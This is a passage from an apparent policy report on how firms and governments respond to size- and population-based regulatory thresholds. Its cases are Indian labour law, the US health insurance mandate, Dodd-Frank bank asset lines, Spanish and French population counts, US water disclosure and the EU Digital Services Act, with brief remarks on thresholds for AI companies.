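To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Bertrand and colleagues built a model in which a large plant can avoid the cost of dismissals by paying a fixed cost to use a staffing company. They lowered only that fixed cost until the model matched the rise in contract labour. This raised the model's estimate of productivity in Indian manufacturing by 7.3%, because workers moved into large plants that had been too small given their productivity. (An earlier version, Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2021), *Contract Labor and Firm Growth in India*, estimated 7.6%.) The gain was a one-off, and the long-run growth rate hardly changed, because large plants developed more new products but new firms faced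 stiffer competition and developed fewer. In the factory data, the share of workers employed by new plants fell by about 11%.

The effect on workers was mixed. Bertrand and colleagues found that contract workers earned about 25% less than similar permanent workers and had no protection against dismissal. But many might otherwise have been day labourers or worked in unregistered workshops, where pay is lower still. Within a year, 32% of contract workers in registered firms moved into a permanent job, a higher rate than from any other kind of work.

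A second model, which the paper calls preliminary, suggests that the spread of contract work raised lifetime welfare by 8% to 9% for people with up to 12 years of schooling and by 18% for those with more. The model holds pay in all other jobs constant, but the paper also finds that contract labour pushed down the wages of permanent workers in large plants, so these estimates probably leave out some of the losses.

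Outsourcing thus let productive plants grow, as a higher threshold might have done. It also made the protection nearly optional for the employers the law was meant to bind, which no legislature had voted for. In November 2025 India replaced the 1947 Act with the Industrial Relations Code, which raises the threshold for needing permission to dismiss workers from 100 employees to 300.

### Health insurance in the United States

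The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires employers with at least 50 full-time-equivalent employees to offer health insurance to everyone who works 30 hours a week or more. Part-time workers count towards the 50 in proportion to their hours, but the employer doesn't have to insure them. An employer can avoid the duty by keeping the firm below 50, or part of it by keeping individual workers below 30 hours. Splitting the firm to stay under the threshold is harder, because the law counts companies with common owners together.

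In 2017 an employer that offered no insurance could owe $2,265 for each full-time employee beyond the first 30. A firm with 50 full-time employees therefore risked a $45,300 penalty, while a firm with 49 risked none. Because the penalty isn't tax-deductible, Mulligan (2020), in *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, calculates that reaching 50 employees could cost a firm as much as paying $68,987 in extra salary.

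The threshold of 50 hardly matters to a firm that would offer insurance anyway, so firms that hold back on hiring should show up as an unusual number of firms just below 50 without insurance. In March 2017 Mulligan surveyed managers and owners at 745 businesses with 2 to 199 full-time employees. He asked about staff and benefits before mentioning the Act, so that political views would not influence the answers.

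Larger firms were generally more likely to offer insurance, but the rate dipped sharply among those with 30 to 49 full-time employees. After allowing for industry, pay and other benefits, Mulligan found that firms with 30 to 49 full-time equivalents were 27 percentage points less likely to offer it. About 6.2 million people worked in firms of that size, so the gap corresponds to 1.7 million workers. At an average of 43 employees per firm, that is about 38,000 firms staying below 50 employees because of the Act.

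That number is quite uncertain. The margin of error on the 27 points alone implies a range of about 10,000 to 66,000 firms. When Mulligan used only the firms' reported size in 2016 to identify those near the line, the gap shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some firms may also have dropped their insurance without changing their size, although Mulligan points out that this wouldn't explain why employment shifted from firms with 50 to 99 workers to firms with 25 to 49.

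Mulligan's best-known figure, about 250,000 missing jobs, also assumes that each of these firms would otherwise have had six more full-time equivalents. With three the total is about 123,000, and with ten about 410,000. He acknowledges that the survey is not well suited to measuring this, and that some of the jobs may have moved to other firms. In a large government survey, the shift towards smaller firms appeared in 2015 but had disappeared by 2018, perhaps because employers expected weak enforcement or repeal. The tax authority sent the first penalty letters for 2016 only in late 2018.

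Employers who kept workers under 30 hours are harder to identify because the mandate applied nationwide, leaving no obvious comparison group. *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment* (Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman, 2022) compares Hawaii with the rest of the country, using monthly household surveys from 2003 to 2016. Hawaii has required employers to insure anyone working more than 20 hours a week since the 1970s, so the federal rule should have changed little there. The paper focuses on shops, hotels and restaurants, where part-time work is common and many full-time workers had no insurance.

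In those industries, the share of workers who worked fewer than 30 hours a week but wanted full-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points relative to Hawaii, or about 500,000 people. Including those who worked exactly 30 hours, the rise was 2.5 points, or nearly 700,000 people. Dillender and colleagues estimate that the increase equaled 17% to 24% of the workers whose hours were at risk. They found no increase in all other industries combined.

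A comparison with a single state could easily mislead, so Dillender and colleagues repeated the calculation with each of the other states and the District of Columbia in Hawaii's place. Only 6% of these substitutes gave a larger effect than Hawaii for work under 30 hours, and none did for work of up to 30 hours. The timing is a bigger problem, because the effect for 2010 to 2013, before the mandate applied to anyone, was about 90% as large as the effect for 2014 to 2016. Dillender and colleagues think employers were adjusting in advance, and newspapers reported that some were. A difference between Hawaii's recovery from the 2008 recession and that of other states could produce a similar pattern, although the result persisted when they adjusted for unemployment and economic output.

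Two earlier studies that Dillender and colleagues review found no overall rise in part-time work. Neither could rule one out, because at most 5% of American workers were in jobs where the mandate required new insurance. A rise of one percentage point across the whole workforce, small enough for a study to miss, would mean a fifth of those workers had lost hours.

### Size, legal form and who counts

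Suppose a firm has work for 60 people, and a duty to its workers begins at 50 employees. The table shows the result of each way the firm could respond.

| Response | People doing the work | Employees on paper | Workers the duty protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the duty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bunching | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Splitting | 60 | 30 and 30 | 0, or 60 with an aggregation rule |
| Outsourcing | 60 | 49, plus 11 at a contractor | 0, or 11 if the contractor has 50 or more |

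Bunching changes the firm's real size, so some work goes undone or moves to a competitor. Splitting changes only the legal form, and outsourcing changes who counts as an employee. The economic loss per firm is therefore largest with bunching, but the people the law should protect go unprotected in all three cases. Like outsourcing, cutting hours below 30 keeps the workers but takes them outside the duty, and it also reduces their pay.

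A graph of firm sizes can't distinguish bunching from splitting, since both put more firms just below the threshold. Onji needed data on the founding of subsidiaries to tell them apart. Outsourcing may leave no cluster at all, because the plant keeps growing. A legislature that looks only for missing firms above its threshold could conclude that the rule is working when it doesn't cover most of the new workers.

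If the trigger were the number of people a service reaches, a firm would have to turn users away to bunch below the threshold. Moving staff to a contractor would not help, because the service would still reach the same number of people.

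## United States banks: asset lines after the 2008 crisis

American banking law measures a bank's size by its assets, which are mostly loans, bonds and cash. In 2008 several very large financial firms failed or nearly failed, and the losses spread through the economy. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which adds duties as a bank grows. The reasoning is that a larger bank does more damage when it fails and can better afford to comply.

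The Act's main asset lines, at $10 billion and $50 billion, leave out nearly all banks. At the end of 2020, only 151 of the country's 5,050 banks held more than $10 billion, according to *Over the Line*, a report for Congress (Labonte and Perkins, 2021). A banking group can't get below a line by splitting into smaller banks, because under the law the parent company's total assets count.

A 2018 law raised the upper line. It released banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from most of the extra duties, kept the duties for banks above $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide whether to apply them to banks in between. The Fed's 2019 rules then sorted large banks into four categories.

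| Assets | Duties that began there before 2018 | Duties that begin there under the 2018 law and 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yearly stress tests run by the bank, a risk committee, a cap on debit card fees, supervision by the consumer protection bureau | The fee cap and the bureau's supervision, plus a ban on trading for the bank's own profit that used to cover smaller banks too |
| $50 billion | Stress tests run by the Fed, stricter capital and liquidity rules, a "living will" | A risk committee and a chief risk officer |
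| $100 billion | Nothing new | Fed stress tests every two years, a yearly capital plan, internal liquidity tests |
| $250 billion | Further capital and liquidity rules | Fed stress tests every year, a living will, a minimum stock of easily sold assets |
| $700 billion | Nothing new | The full liquidity rules, with daily reporting |

A stress test calculates whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and a living will is a plan for closing it in an orderly way. Regulators also use criteria other than assets. Northern Trust, with about $150 billion, is in the second-strictest category because it does so much business overseas. The strictest category depends on a score in which size is one of about a dozen indicators. In 2020 that category included eight US banks, the six largest plus the 11th and 15th largest.

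### What banks did near the lines

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, which measures how share prices move when news of a law comes out. The results implied that investors expected banks above the thresholds to bear higher net costs. They also studied banks slightly below a threshold, which for the lower threshold meant those with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets. These banks' assets and loans grew more slowly, and they charged higher interest on commercial loans. Their lending grew more slowly only in comparison with smaller banks, and it grew faster than that of larger ones.

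In *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021) found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then grew faster as they crossed that line, mainly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016.

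A merger spreads the fixed compliance cost over far more business than growing gradually past the asset threshold would. But banks earned a lower return on their assets while they waited to merge, and the banks they then bought were larger and riskier than usual. A rule meant to make banks safer therefore encouraged some of them to take on risk.

Ballew and colleagues disagree with Bouwman and colleagues about the effect on borrowers. Among banks approaching the line, they found no change in small-business lending or in loan rates, which they measured from banks' income statements and from advertised rates on small construction loans. The banks seem to have held fewer securities instead. Bouwman and colleagues had studied syndicated loans, which several banks fund together for large companies, so both results could be right. Ballew and colleagues' estimates are somewhat fragile. When they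 compared each bank only with itself over time, the effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

### What the bunching implies about cost

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching of banks just below $10 billion in assets to estimate what the rules cost. Before Dodd-Frank, there were 109 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion for every 100 with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 42 for every 100. The paper found no such gap at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain it.

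They treat the rules as a tax, τ, on the profits of any bank above the line. For the largest bank that still chooses to stay below the line, the tax equals the profit it loses by staying small, which gives

1 − τ = (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the gap between the bank's preferred size and the line, in natural logarithms. Suppose that bank would prefer $11 billion. Stopping at $10 billion makes it 9.1% smaller. But a smaller bank needs fewer deposits and can pay less interest on them, and in the model its profit per dollar of assets rises by 9.5%. Total profit therefore falls by only about 0.4%, so a tax of 0.4% is enough to keep such a bank at $10 billion. Even a cheap rule can cause visible bunching.

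Crossing the $10 billion asset line costs a bank an estimated 0.41% of its yearly profit, and crossing the $50 billion line costs a further 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, the total is about $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. Surveys of banks had produced much higher figures, including 1.8% and 9.9% of profits, but banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. A comparison of administrative spending on either side of $10 billion found almost no extra cost, but it misses burdens that don't appear as expenses, such as higher capital requirements.

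The model behind the estimate treats a bank at $9.9 billion as settled at that size, but most of the banks that Ballew and colleagues followed were waiting for a merger. The cluster below the line may therefore reflect the time it takes to find a suitable bank to buy, as well as the cost of the rules.

The 2018 law provides a way to check whether banks were responding to the thresholds. Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion, where the fee cap remained, and almost vanished at $50 billion, though they had only one year of data after the change. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), which used data up to 2023, found less bunching below $50 billion and about twice as many banks growing past it. It also found new clusters below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Five banks still passed $100 billion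 after the change, compared with four before it, although pandemic deposits and inflation were increasing every bank's assets at the time.

Bunching could also be partly what lawmakers want. In a 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, economists who had found signs of avoidance at $10 billion argued that the danger a bank poses can grow with its size, and that duties which rise with size might limit it more efficiently than blunter methods. This defence works better at $250 billion than at $10 billion, since hardly anyone thinks the failure of an $11 billion bank would threaten the financial system. It doesn't work for rules about customers. Banks with more than $250 million in assets faced a more rigorous assessment of whether they served their local communities, and from 1996 to 2004 an unusual number of banks kept their assets slightly below that line, according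 to a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small*.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, roughly triple the amount three years earlier. That put it in the lowest of the four categories for large banks. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, about half the size, failed on 12 March. The government guaranteed every deposit at both banks because it feared runs on other banks.

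A bank well below the $250 billion line did the kind of damage that the stricter rules exist to prevent. Total assets were partly useful as a measure, since they placed the bank among the few dozen largest in the country, but they didn't show how quickly customers could withdraw their money or how much the bank would lose by selling its bonds to pay them. The additional criteria didn't capture these risks either. A bank in its category had to keep a minimum stock of easily sold assets only if it had more than $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which is mainly money from other financial firms and largely excludes deposits from start-ups.

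Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published in April. It blamed the bank's managers for failing to control their risks, and the Fed's own supervisors for underestimating the problems and doing too little about those they found. It also blamed the 2018 law and the rules that followed, which had lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. The review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), said stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

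Defenders of the 2018 law replied that the threshold was not the problem. The Fed's inspector general, an internal watchdog, also investigated. According to *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), by the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general was harder on the supervisors than Barr had been, and blamed the looser rules for weak supervision only for the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion of assets. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, by the think tank American Action Forum, pointed instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises.

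Supervisors had seen some of the weaknesses and could have acted under the rules they had, so the reply has merit. But the two explanations overlap. The Fed also organises its supervision by size, with one framework for banks of $10 billion to $100 billion and another for larger banks, so a fast-growing bank changes supervisors as well as rules when it crosses $100 billion. The exception in the inspector general's findings also covers exactly the band that Congress had released in 2018.

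The opposite error is also possible, because small banks can do great harm together. Labonte and Perkins note that 438 of the 507 banks that failed from 2008 to 2014 had less than $1 billion in assets. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, more than a thousand mostly small lenders failed, costing taxpayers about $124 billion by one estimate. An asset line applies to each bank separately, so it doesn't account for many banks making the same mistake at once.

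Assets can also grow without any decision by the bank. When pandemic relief payments flowed into bank accounts in 2020, some banks were about to cross an asset line only because their customers had more money. Regulators let banks that had under $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 use their 2019 year-end totals until the start of 2022.

### Regulating the firm or the activity

All these lines apply to a firm because of its size, an approach financial regulators call entity-based. The alternative, which they call activity-based, is to regulate an activity, such as lending, whoever does it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also call their proposal on AI developers entity-based.

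IMF staff (2014) illustrated what each approach misses. If rules cover only banks, lending can move to companies that aren't banks, and if they cover only lending, a firm can move into another activity that no rule covers.

The usual argument for activity-based rules is that fairness requires the same regulation for all firms that offer the same service and create the same risks. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, reject the idea that either approach must produce a level playing field when the aim is to protect the financial system. A rule meant to keep financial services running, and scaled to the damage a firm's failure would do, should weigh more on a larger firm than on a smaller competitor making the same loans. In their definitions, an activity-based rule limits one activity on its own, whereas an entity-based rule limits the combination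 of activities inside a firm.

Silicon Valley Bank shows why a bank's assets and funding need to be considered together. It held government-backed bonds, which are among the safest investments, and took deposits from businesses, which is ordinary banking. The danger came from buying long-term bonds with money that customers could withdraw in a day, and regulators applying separate rules to bonds and deposits could easily have missed it.

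Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the financial regulators. The council could designate a nonbank company for supervision by the Fed or recommend stricter rules for an activity. In December 2014 it voted 9 to 1 to designate the insurer MetLife, after a 17-month review in which the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), the council relied on the harm that financial distress at MetLife could cause, not on the nature or scale of its activities.

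MetLife sued, and won in 2016. The judge found that the council could lawfully designate such a company, but that it had dropped an earlier promise to assess how likely the company was to get into trouble, without explaining why, and had refused to consider what designation would cost. The government appealed, but the Trump administration changed course. In November 2017 the Treasury recommended focusing on activities, and in January 2018 the two sides ended the case, leaving MetLife free of the stricter rules. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Pulls Back from MetLife's 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Designation* (2018) notes that the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital had already been released.

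Designation avoids a notch because companies have no published figure to stay below, but it brings long investigations and lawsuits. It can still change a firm's size. ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife Wins Epic Battle With Federal Regulators* (2018) reports that MetLife moved its individual life insurance and annuity business into a separate company, Brighthouse Financial, partly because of the designation. In Japan, a company that split to keep a tax break defeated the purpose of the threshold, but a real split into independent companies may serve the purpose of a rule meant to limit the damage from a single failure.

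The activity-based approach in the United States is weak because the council can only make recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, it had done so only once, in 2012, when it asked the securities regulator to reform money market funds. The regulator adopted reforms in 2014. In *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), three legal scholars objected to the Treasury's shift of focus away from firms such as AIG and Lehman Brothers, whose troubles had spread in 2008.

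Rules that apply to an activity often need a threshold too, which can be the number of people served. Companies that collect mortgage payments, whether or not they are banks, are exempt from certain duties if they handle fewer than 5,000 mortgages. This is close to a trigger based on affected population, and it is better suited to rules that protect individual borrowers than to rules meant to prevent a financial crisis.

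### The guidance on banks' models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their own losses. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on checking such models. They expect the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking, according to a bulletin from the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks. A bank that ignores the guidance won't face criticism for that alone, so the guidance gives banks little reason to keep their assets below $30 billion.

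The guidance covers some AI but not generative AI, which produces text and images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on both. The exception for smaller banks depends on a bank's models and business, not on how many people the models are used to assess. A bank with $25 billion of assets could use one simple model to score a million loan applicants a year and remain outside the group the guidance was written for.

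## Towns and water suppliers: rules that count residents or customers

A law based on the number of people an organisation serves blocks most of the ways firms avoid headcount thresholds, but whoever supplies that number may have a reason to misreport it. Many governments tie money or duties to the number of people who live in a town or drink a supplier's water, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how honestly people report such counts.

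### Spain's ghost residents

Spain's central government pays each municipality a yearly grant that depends mostly on its population. The amount per resident rises at 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 inhabitants, and the higher rate applies to every resident, including those below the line. Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2015), in *'Hold That Ghost'*, give the amounts for 2005:

| Inhabitants | Grant per resident | Gain from just crossing into this band |
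|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | €96 | – |
| 5,001 to 20,000 | €113 | €85,000 a year |
| 20,001 to 50,000 | €125 | €240,000 a year |
| Over 50,000 | €135 | €500,000 a year |

Crossing a line brings money here, so any bunching should appear just above it.

Until 1997 the grants were based on counts in which the national statistics office, the INE, visited every household. Those counts could be years out of date. In 1998 the government switched to municipalities' own population registers and relied on the INE's computer checks to catch errors.

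The INE could delete people who had died or had registered in another Spanish town. It had more trouble removing immigrants who had gone home without telling the town hall and owners of holiday homes who lived elsewhere for most of the year. Municipalities had little reason to remove either group. The mayor of Cardona, a small town near Barcelona, wrote to all residents asking them to help enlarge the register so that the town wouldn't lose money. In Santa Cruz de Tenerife, an INE audit released in 2009 found nearly 15,000 doubtful residents, about 7% of the city, including whole blocks of neighbours who did not exist. By one estimate, the city had received €40 million too much over ten years.

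To see how common this was, Foremny and colleagues used official population figures from 1998 to 2011 to count the municipalities in each band of 50 residents around the 5,000 line. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands further away to estimate how many municipalities each band near the line would have if the grant had no effect. There were fewer municipalities than expected between about 3,850 and 5,000 residents, and more than expected between 5,000 and 5,800.

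The 14 yearly counts together showed an excess of 362 municipalities above the 5,000-resident line, or about 26 in a typical year. Roughly 10% of the municipalities that belonged between 3,850 and 5,000 had crossed the line. The exaggeration averaged 62 residents across all municipalities in that range, or about 600 for each one that crossed.

Census counts, which town halls don't control, show no jump at 5,000 residents, which suggests that municipalities were not crossing the threshold through real growth, for example by building houses. Foremny and colleagues also looked at municipalities that reported more than 5,000 residents in January 2002 although the census had found fewer than 5,000 two months earlier. These tended to have many foreign residents, low voter turnout and a mayor who had won the last election comfortably. The published version, *'Ghost citizens'* (Foremny, Jofre Monseny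 and Solé Ollé, 2017), identifies the incorrect treatment of foreign residents as the main channel of over-reporting.

Municipalities above the 5,000 line have to provide public parks, waste treatment, sports facilities and a library, which was the original reason for their higher grant. Spending on these services does not rise at the line, so the duties were apparently enforced too loosely to deter municipalities from crossing it.

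Foremny and colleagues estimate that around €40 million a year was misallocated, out of about €2.85 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that municipalities far from any threshold respond to grants as much as the average municipality near 5,000 residents does. For comparison, the 2001 census cost €162 million, or about €16 million for each year until the next census.

The INE gradually improved its checks. After the 2001 census it made municipalities justify or remove the discrepancies, which took until the end of 2004. From 2005, immigrants from outside the EU had to renew their registration every two years, and in December of that year the INE deleted the entries of those who had registered before December 2003 and not renewed. In 2009 it began comparing the registers with the interior ministry's database of identity documents.

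The excess above 5,000 was 155 in the years up to 2005 and 35 from 2006 to 2011, when a standard statistical test no longer detects a break at 5,000. (The two figures don't add up to 362 because the estimate covers a narrower range of sizes in each period.) The grant still jumped at 5,000 in the later years, so the drop is more likely due to better checking than to a weaker motive.

### Mayors who count their own towns

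In France, Italy and Germany, population thresholds help determine the size of a town's council and the mayor's salary. France has set council sizes this way since 1789. In *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds*, Eggers, Freier and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of municipalities at each population size, separately above and below the thresholds, and compared the two estimates at the threshold. The estimates should be about equal if nobody interferes with the count.

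Italy had almost four times as many municipalities just above the population thresholds where rules change as just below them, in censuses from 1961 to 2001. France had about 27% more just above than just below in eight censuses from 1962 to 2011, and Germany had about 7% more in yearly figures from 1998 to 2007. Eggers and colleagues found no jump in any of the three countries at made-up thresholds where no rule changes.

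The mayor's pay seems to matter a good deal. In France the excess was about 64% at population thresholds where the mayor's salary rises, but only 15% at those where the council grows and the salary doesn't. French and Italian mayors also supervise the local part of the census and hire the census takers, so they can influence the count that sets their own pay.

Eggers and colleagues describe three ways officials can push a town's count over a population threshold. They can invent residents, or they can persuade real people to move in or change their official address. The third way, which the paper calls selective precision, needs no false entries. With a threshold of 1,000, for example, a mayor orders a recheck of recent arrivals if the count is 999 but not if it is 1,001. This biases the counts upwards overall, even if every added resident is genuine.

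Municipalities one resident short of a population threshold appear much more likely to have adjusted their figures than those five or ten short, so officials probably knew the count almost exactly before they acted. This pattern is more consistent with a late recheck, or a friend moving into an empty flat, than with a new housing estate.

An official at INSEE, France's statistics agency, had noticed the pattern by 1972. The pattern has weakened since the 1980s, particularly sharply in the 1999 census, when INSEE tightened its oversight and took special care to count students only once. Later censuses drew on local tax files. Studies of Sweden and Finland, where population figures are highly centralised and linked to administrative records, have found no manipulation.

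All this concerns population thresholds that officials wanted to exceed. Where a threshold brings stricter financial oversight, Eggers and colleagues would expect unusually many municipalities just below it, but they don't test this separately. A threshold can also create opposing incentives. Italian mayors earn more in municipalities with over 5,000 inhabitants, but from 2001 only those municipalities faced limits on their budgets. The Italian data end in that year, too early to show which incentive was stronger.

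### A duty that grows with the number of customers

American drinking water law is a case where a higher count brings a burden. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems*, federal standards begin at 15 connections or 25 people. In 1996 Congress also required suppliers that serve residents to write a yearly report for their customers on the contaminants in the water and any standards the supplier had broken. The first reports covered 1998, and MassDEP's *In the Main* (2026), a newsletter from the Massachusetts regulator, reminded suppliers that the latest were due on 1 July. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, set out how delivery depends on the number of people served:

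| People served | How the supplier must deliver the report | Suppliers in their data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | In public, for example in a local newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By mail | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and online | 415 |

Since 2013, suppliers with a mailing duty may put the report online and mail only a notice of where to find it.

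Fewer than one supplier in ten serves more than 10,000 people, but those suppliers provide water to about 83% of all customers. A duty that starts at that size therefore covers water for most customers while exempting most suppliers. It also falls on the suppliers that can best afford it, because fixed compliance costs are higher per household at small systems. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting an updated limit on arsenic cost $407 per household at the smallest suppliers and $1 at the largest. The number of people served is a good proxy for both harm and ability to pay in this industry, since a water company can't serve a million people with a dozen employees and a rented server, as an AI company might.

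Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail their reports with the change at smaller suppliers that did not. This comparison removes lasting differences between the groups and any shared trend. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the researchers' own summary, reports that large suppliers had broken the rules about once every two years before 1998. The mailing duty cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

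Baker and colleagues later extended the analysis to 46,900 suppliers across the country, from 1990 to 2001. They paired each supplier above a size threshold with one below it that had the same region, type of ownership and water source, and a similar record of violations. They also allowed for effects that change gradually with size, so that the estimate would pick up only an abrupt change at the threshold.

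Suppliers serving more than 500 people, which had to publish their report, averaged 0.039 fewer health violations a year than expected from the record of suppliers that did not have to. This was a fall of about a third from their earlier average of about 0.119, or roughly 800 fewer violations a year across the 21,053 suppliers above the threshold. The effect was still there in 2001, and the same test with false starting dates between 1994 and 1997 showed none.

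The national result supports disclosure but not mailing in particular. Mailing made no significant difference in the paired comparison at 10,000 people, though a model with all the duties together estimated a small extra effect. The finding for publishing disappears in one check that leaves out suppliers with 10,000 or more customers and allows for a curved relation between size and violations, so the larger suppliers may account for much of the response.

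It is also unclear why the reports worked. Water suppliers are local monopolies, so customers can hardly go elsewhere. Bennear and Olmstead first thought that suppliers feared a political reaction from customers. The national study found no consistent difference in how suppliers responded based on their customers' income, race, education or voting. Baker and colleagues now lean towards the view that suppliers improved their own procedures.

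### Have suppliers understated their customers?

A supplier with 10,050 customers could save on postage by reporting 9,950. Baker and colleagues don't test for such misreporting. The federal environmental agency could not supply past population figures, so they had to sort suppliers by the number served in 2014. They also reran the analysis at the 501 line, excluding suppliers within 10%, then 20%, then 30% of it. The result held and the sample shrank only a little, which suggests that there was no large cluster near the line. This evidence is weak, but it gives no sign of misreporting.

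Suppliers also had little reason to stay under 10,000. A report costs little to print, and the other known advantage was access to a federal fund for technical help, worth less than $350 a year per supplier if they had shared it equally. A 2018 law required the agency to make suppliers above 10,000 issue two reports a year, which would make crossing that line somewhat more expensive.

The evidence that suppliers manipulated the water tests is better. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research in Massachusetts which found that suppliers sampled their water strategically to avoid detecting violations. Checking this nationally would have meant collecting paper records for every supplier, so the researchers can't rule out that part of the fall in violations comes from less honest sampling. State governments also reported only about 76% of health violations correctly to the federal database. Even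 when a trigger is hard to manipulate, the duty itself may be easy to evade.

### Who counts and what the count brings

A count run by the central government can also be dishonest. In Brazil the central government handled the population figures for municipal grants, and a 2012 study by Litschig, summarised by Foremny and colleagues, found that it inflated the figures for towns run by its political allies. The INE and INSEE improved their countries' figures because they could check them against other records, and presumably because they gained nothing from a higher total in any one town.

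People may avoid being counted if it costs them money. After Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, millions of voters disappeared from the electoral register, and some local authorities and academics suspected that they were trying to avoid the tax.

A duty on AI services that reach many people would be a burden, like the water reports, so companies would have a reason to keep their counts low. They would also do the counting themselves, as Spanish town halls did, and there is no census of chatbot users to check their figures against. A company near the threshold could easily be selectively precise by counting only people with accounts, removing suspected duplicates with unusual care, and choosing a strict definition of "active". Each choice might be defensible, and similar disputes have already arisen over the user counts of online platforms in the EU.

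The problem is smaller for a system that judges people, such as a hiring tool, because an inspector could count the applications. It is also smaller when the true count is far from the threshold. The largest increases in reported population among Spanish municipalities were about 30%, from 3,850 to just over 5,000. A chatbot company with five million users would have to hide more than 80% of them to get below a threshold of one million, and its servers, payments and advertising claims would make that hard to believe.

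## The EU Digital Services Act: a line at 45 million users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on social networks, online marketplaces and search engines, uses both firm size and affected population as triggers. It exempts small firms from many duties, but a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU takes on the heaviest duties, however few people work for it. The companies do most of the counting of users themselves.

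### Two tests in one law

The Act imposes duties in tiers. Every company that carries or stores other people's content has a few basic duties. Companies that store it must also let people report illegal material. An online platform, which stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, must also handle complaints from users whose posts it removes, avoid designs that trick people into choices, and explain its advertising and recommendations. A marketplace must also check who its sellers are.

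Articles 19 and 29 exempt small enterprises from nearly all of these platform and marketplace duties, and Article 15 exempts them from reporting on how they moderate content. The definition comes from the Commission's 2003 recommendation, which counts linked companies together. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. A firm loses that status only after exceeding the limits two years in a row, and then has 12 months before the duties begin.

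Article 33 contains the user test. It applies to a platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated it as "very large". Article 19 then withdraws the small-firm exemption, so a platform with 12 employees and 50 million users would owe everything. Paragraph 52 of the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) goes through the added duties:

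| Article | What a very large service must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks to society that its design or functioning creates |
| 35 | Reduce those risks, for instance by changing features or terms of use |
| 36 | Take special measures in a crisis, if the Commission requires them |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling |
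| 39 | Publish an archive of the advertisements it shows |
| 40 | Give researchers access to some of its data |
| 41 | Set up an internal compliance department |
| 42 | Publish additional transparency reports |
| 43 | Pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising it |

The European Commission also becomes the service's supervisor, alongside a national regulator, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and very large online search engines) records three fines up to November 2026: €120 million for X, €200 million for the marketplace Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, another marketplace.

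Amazon challenged its designation by arguing that online shops don't create the society-wide risks that the duties are meant to reduce. It did not dispute that its shop had more than 45 million users. The court upheld the designation in November 2025, though it agreed that the duties restrict a company's freedom to do business, since they can cost a lot and change how it works.

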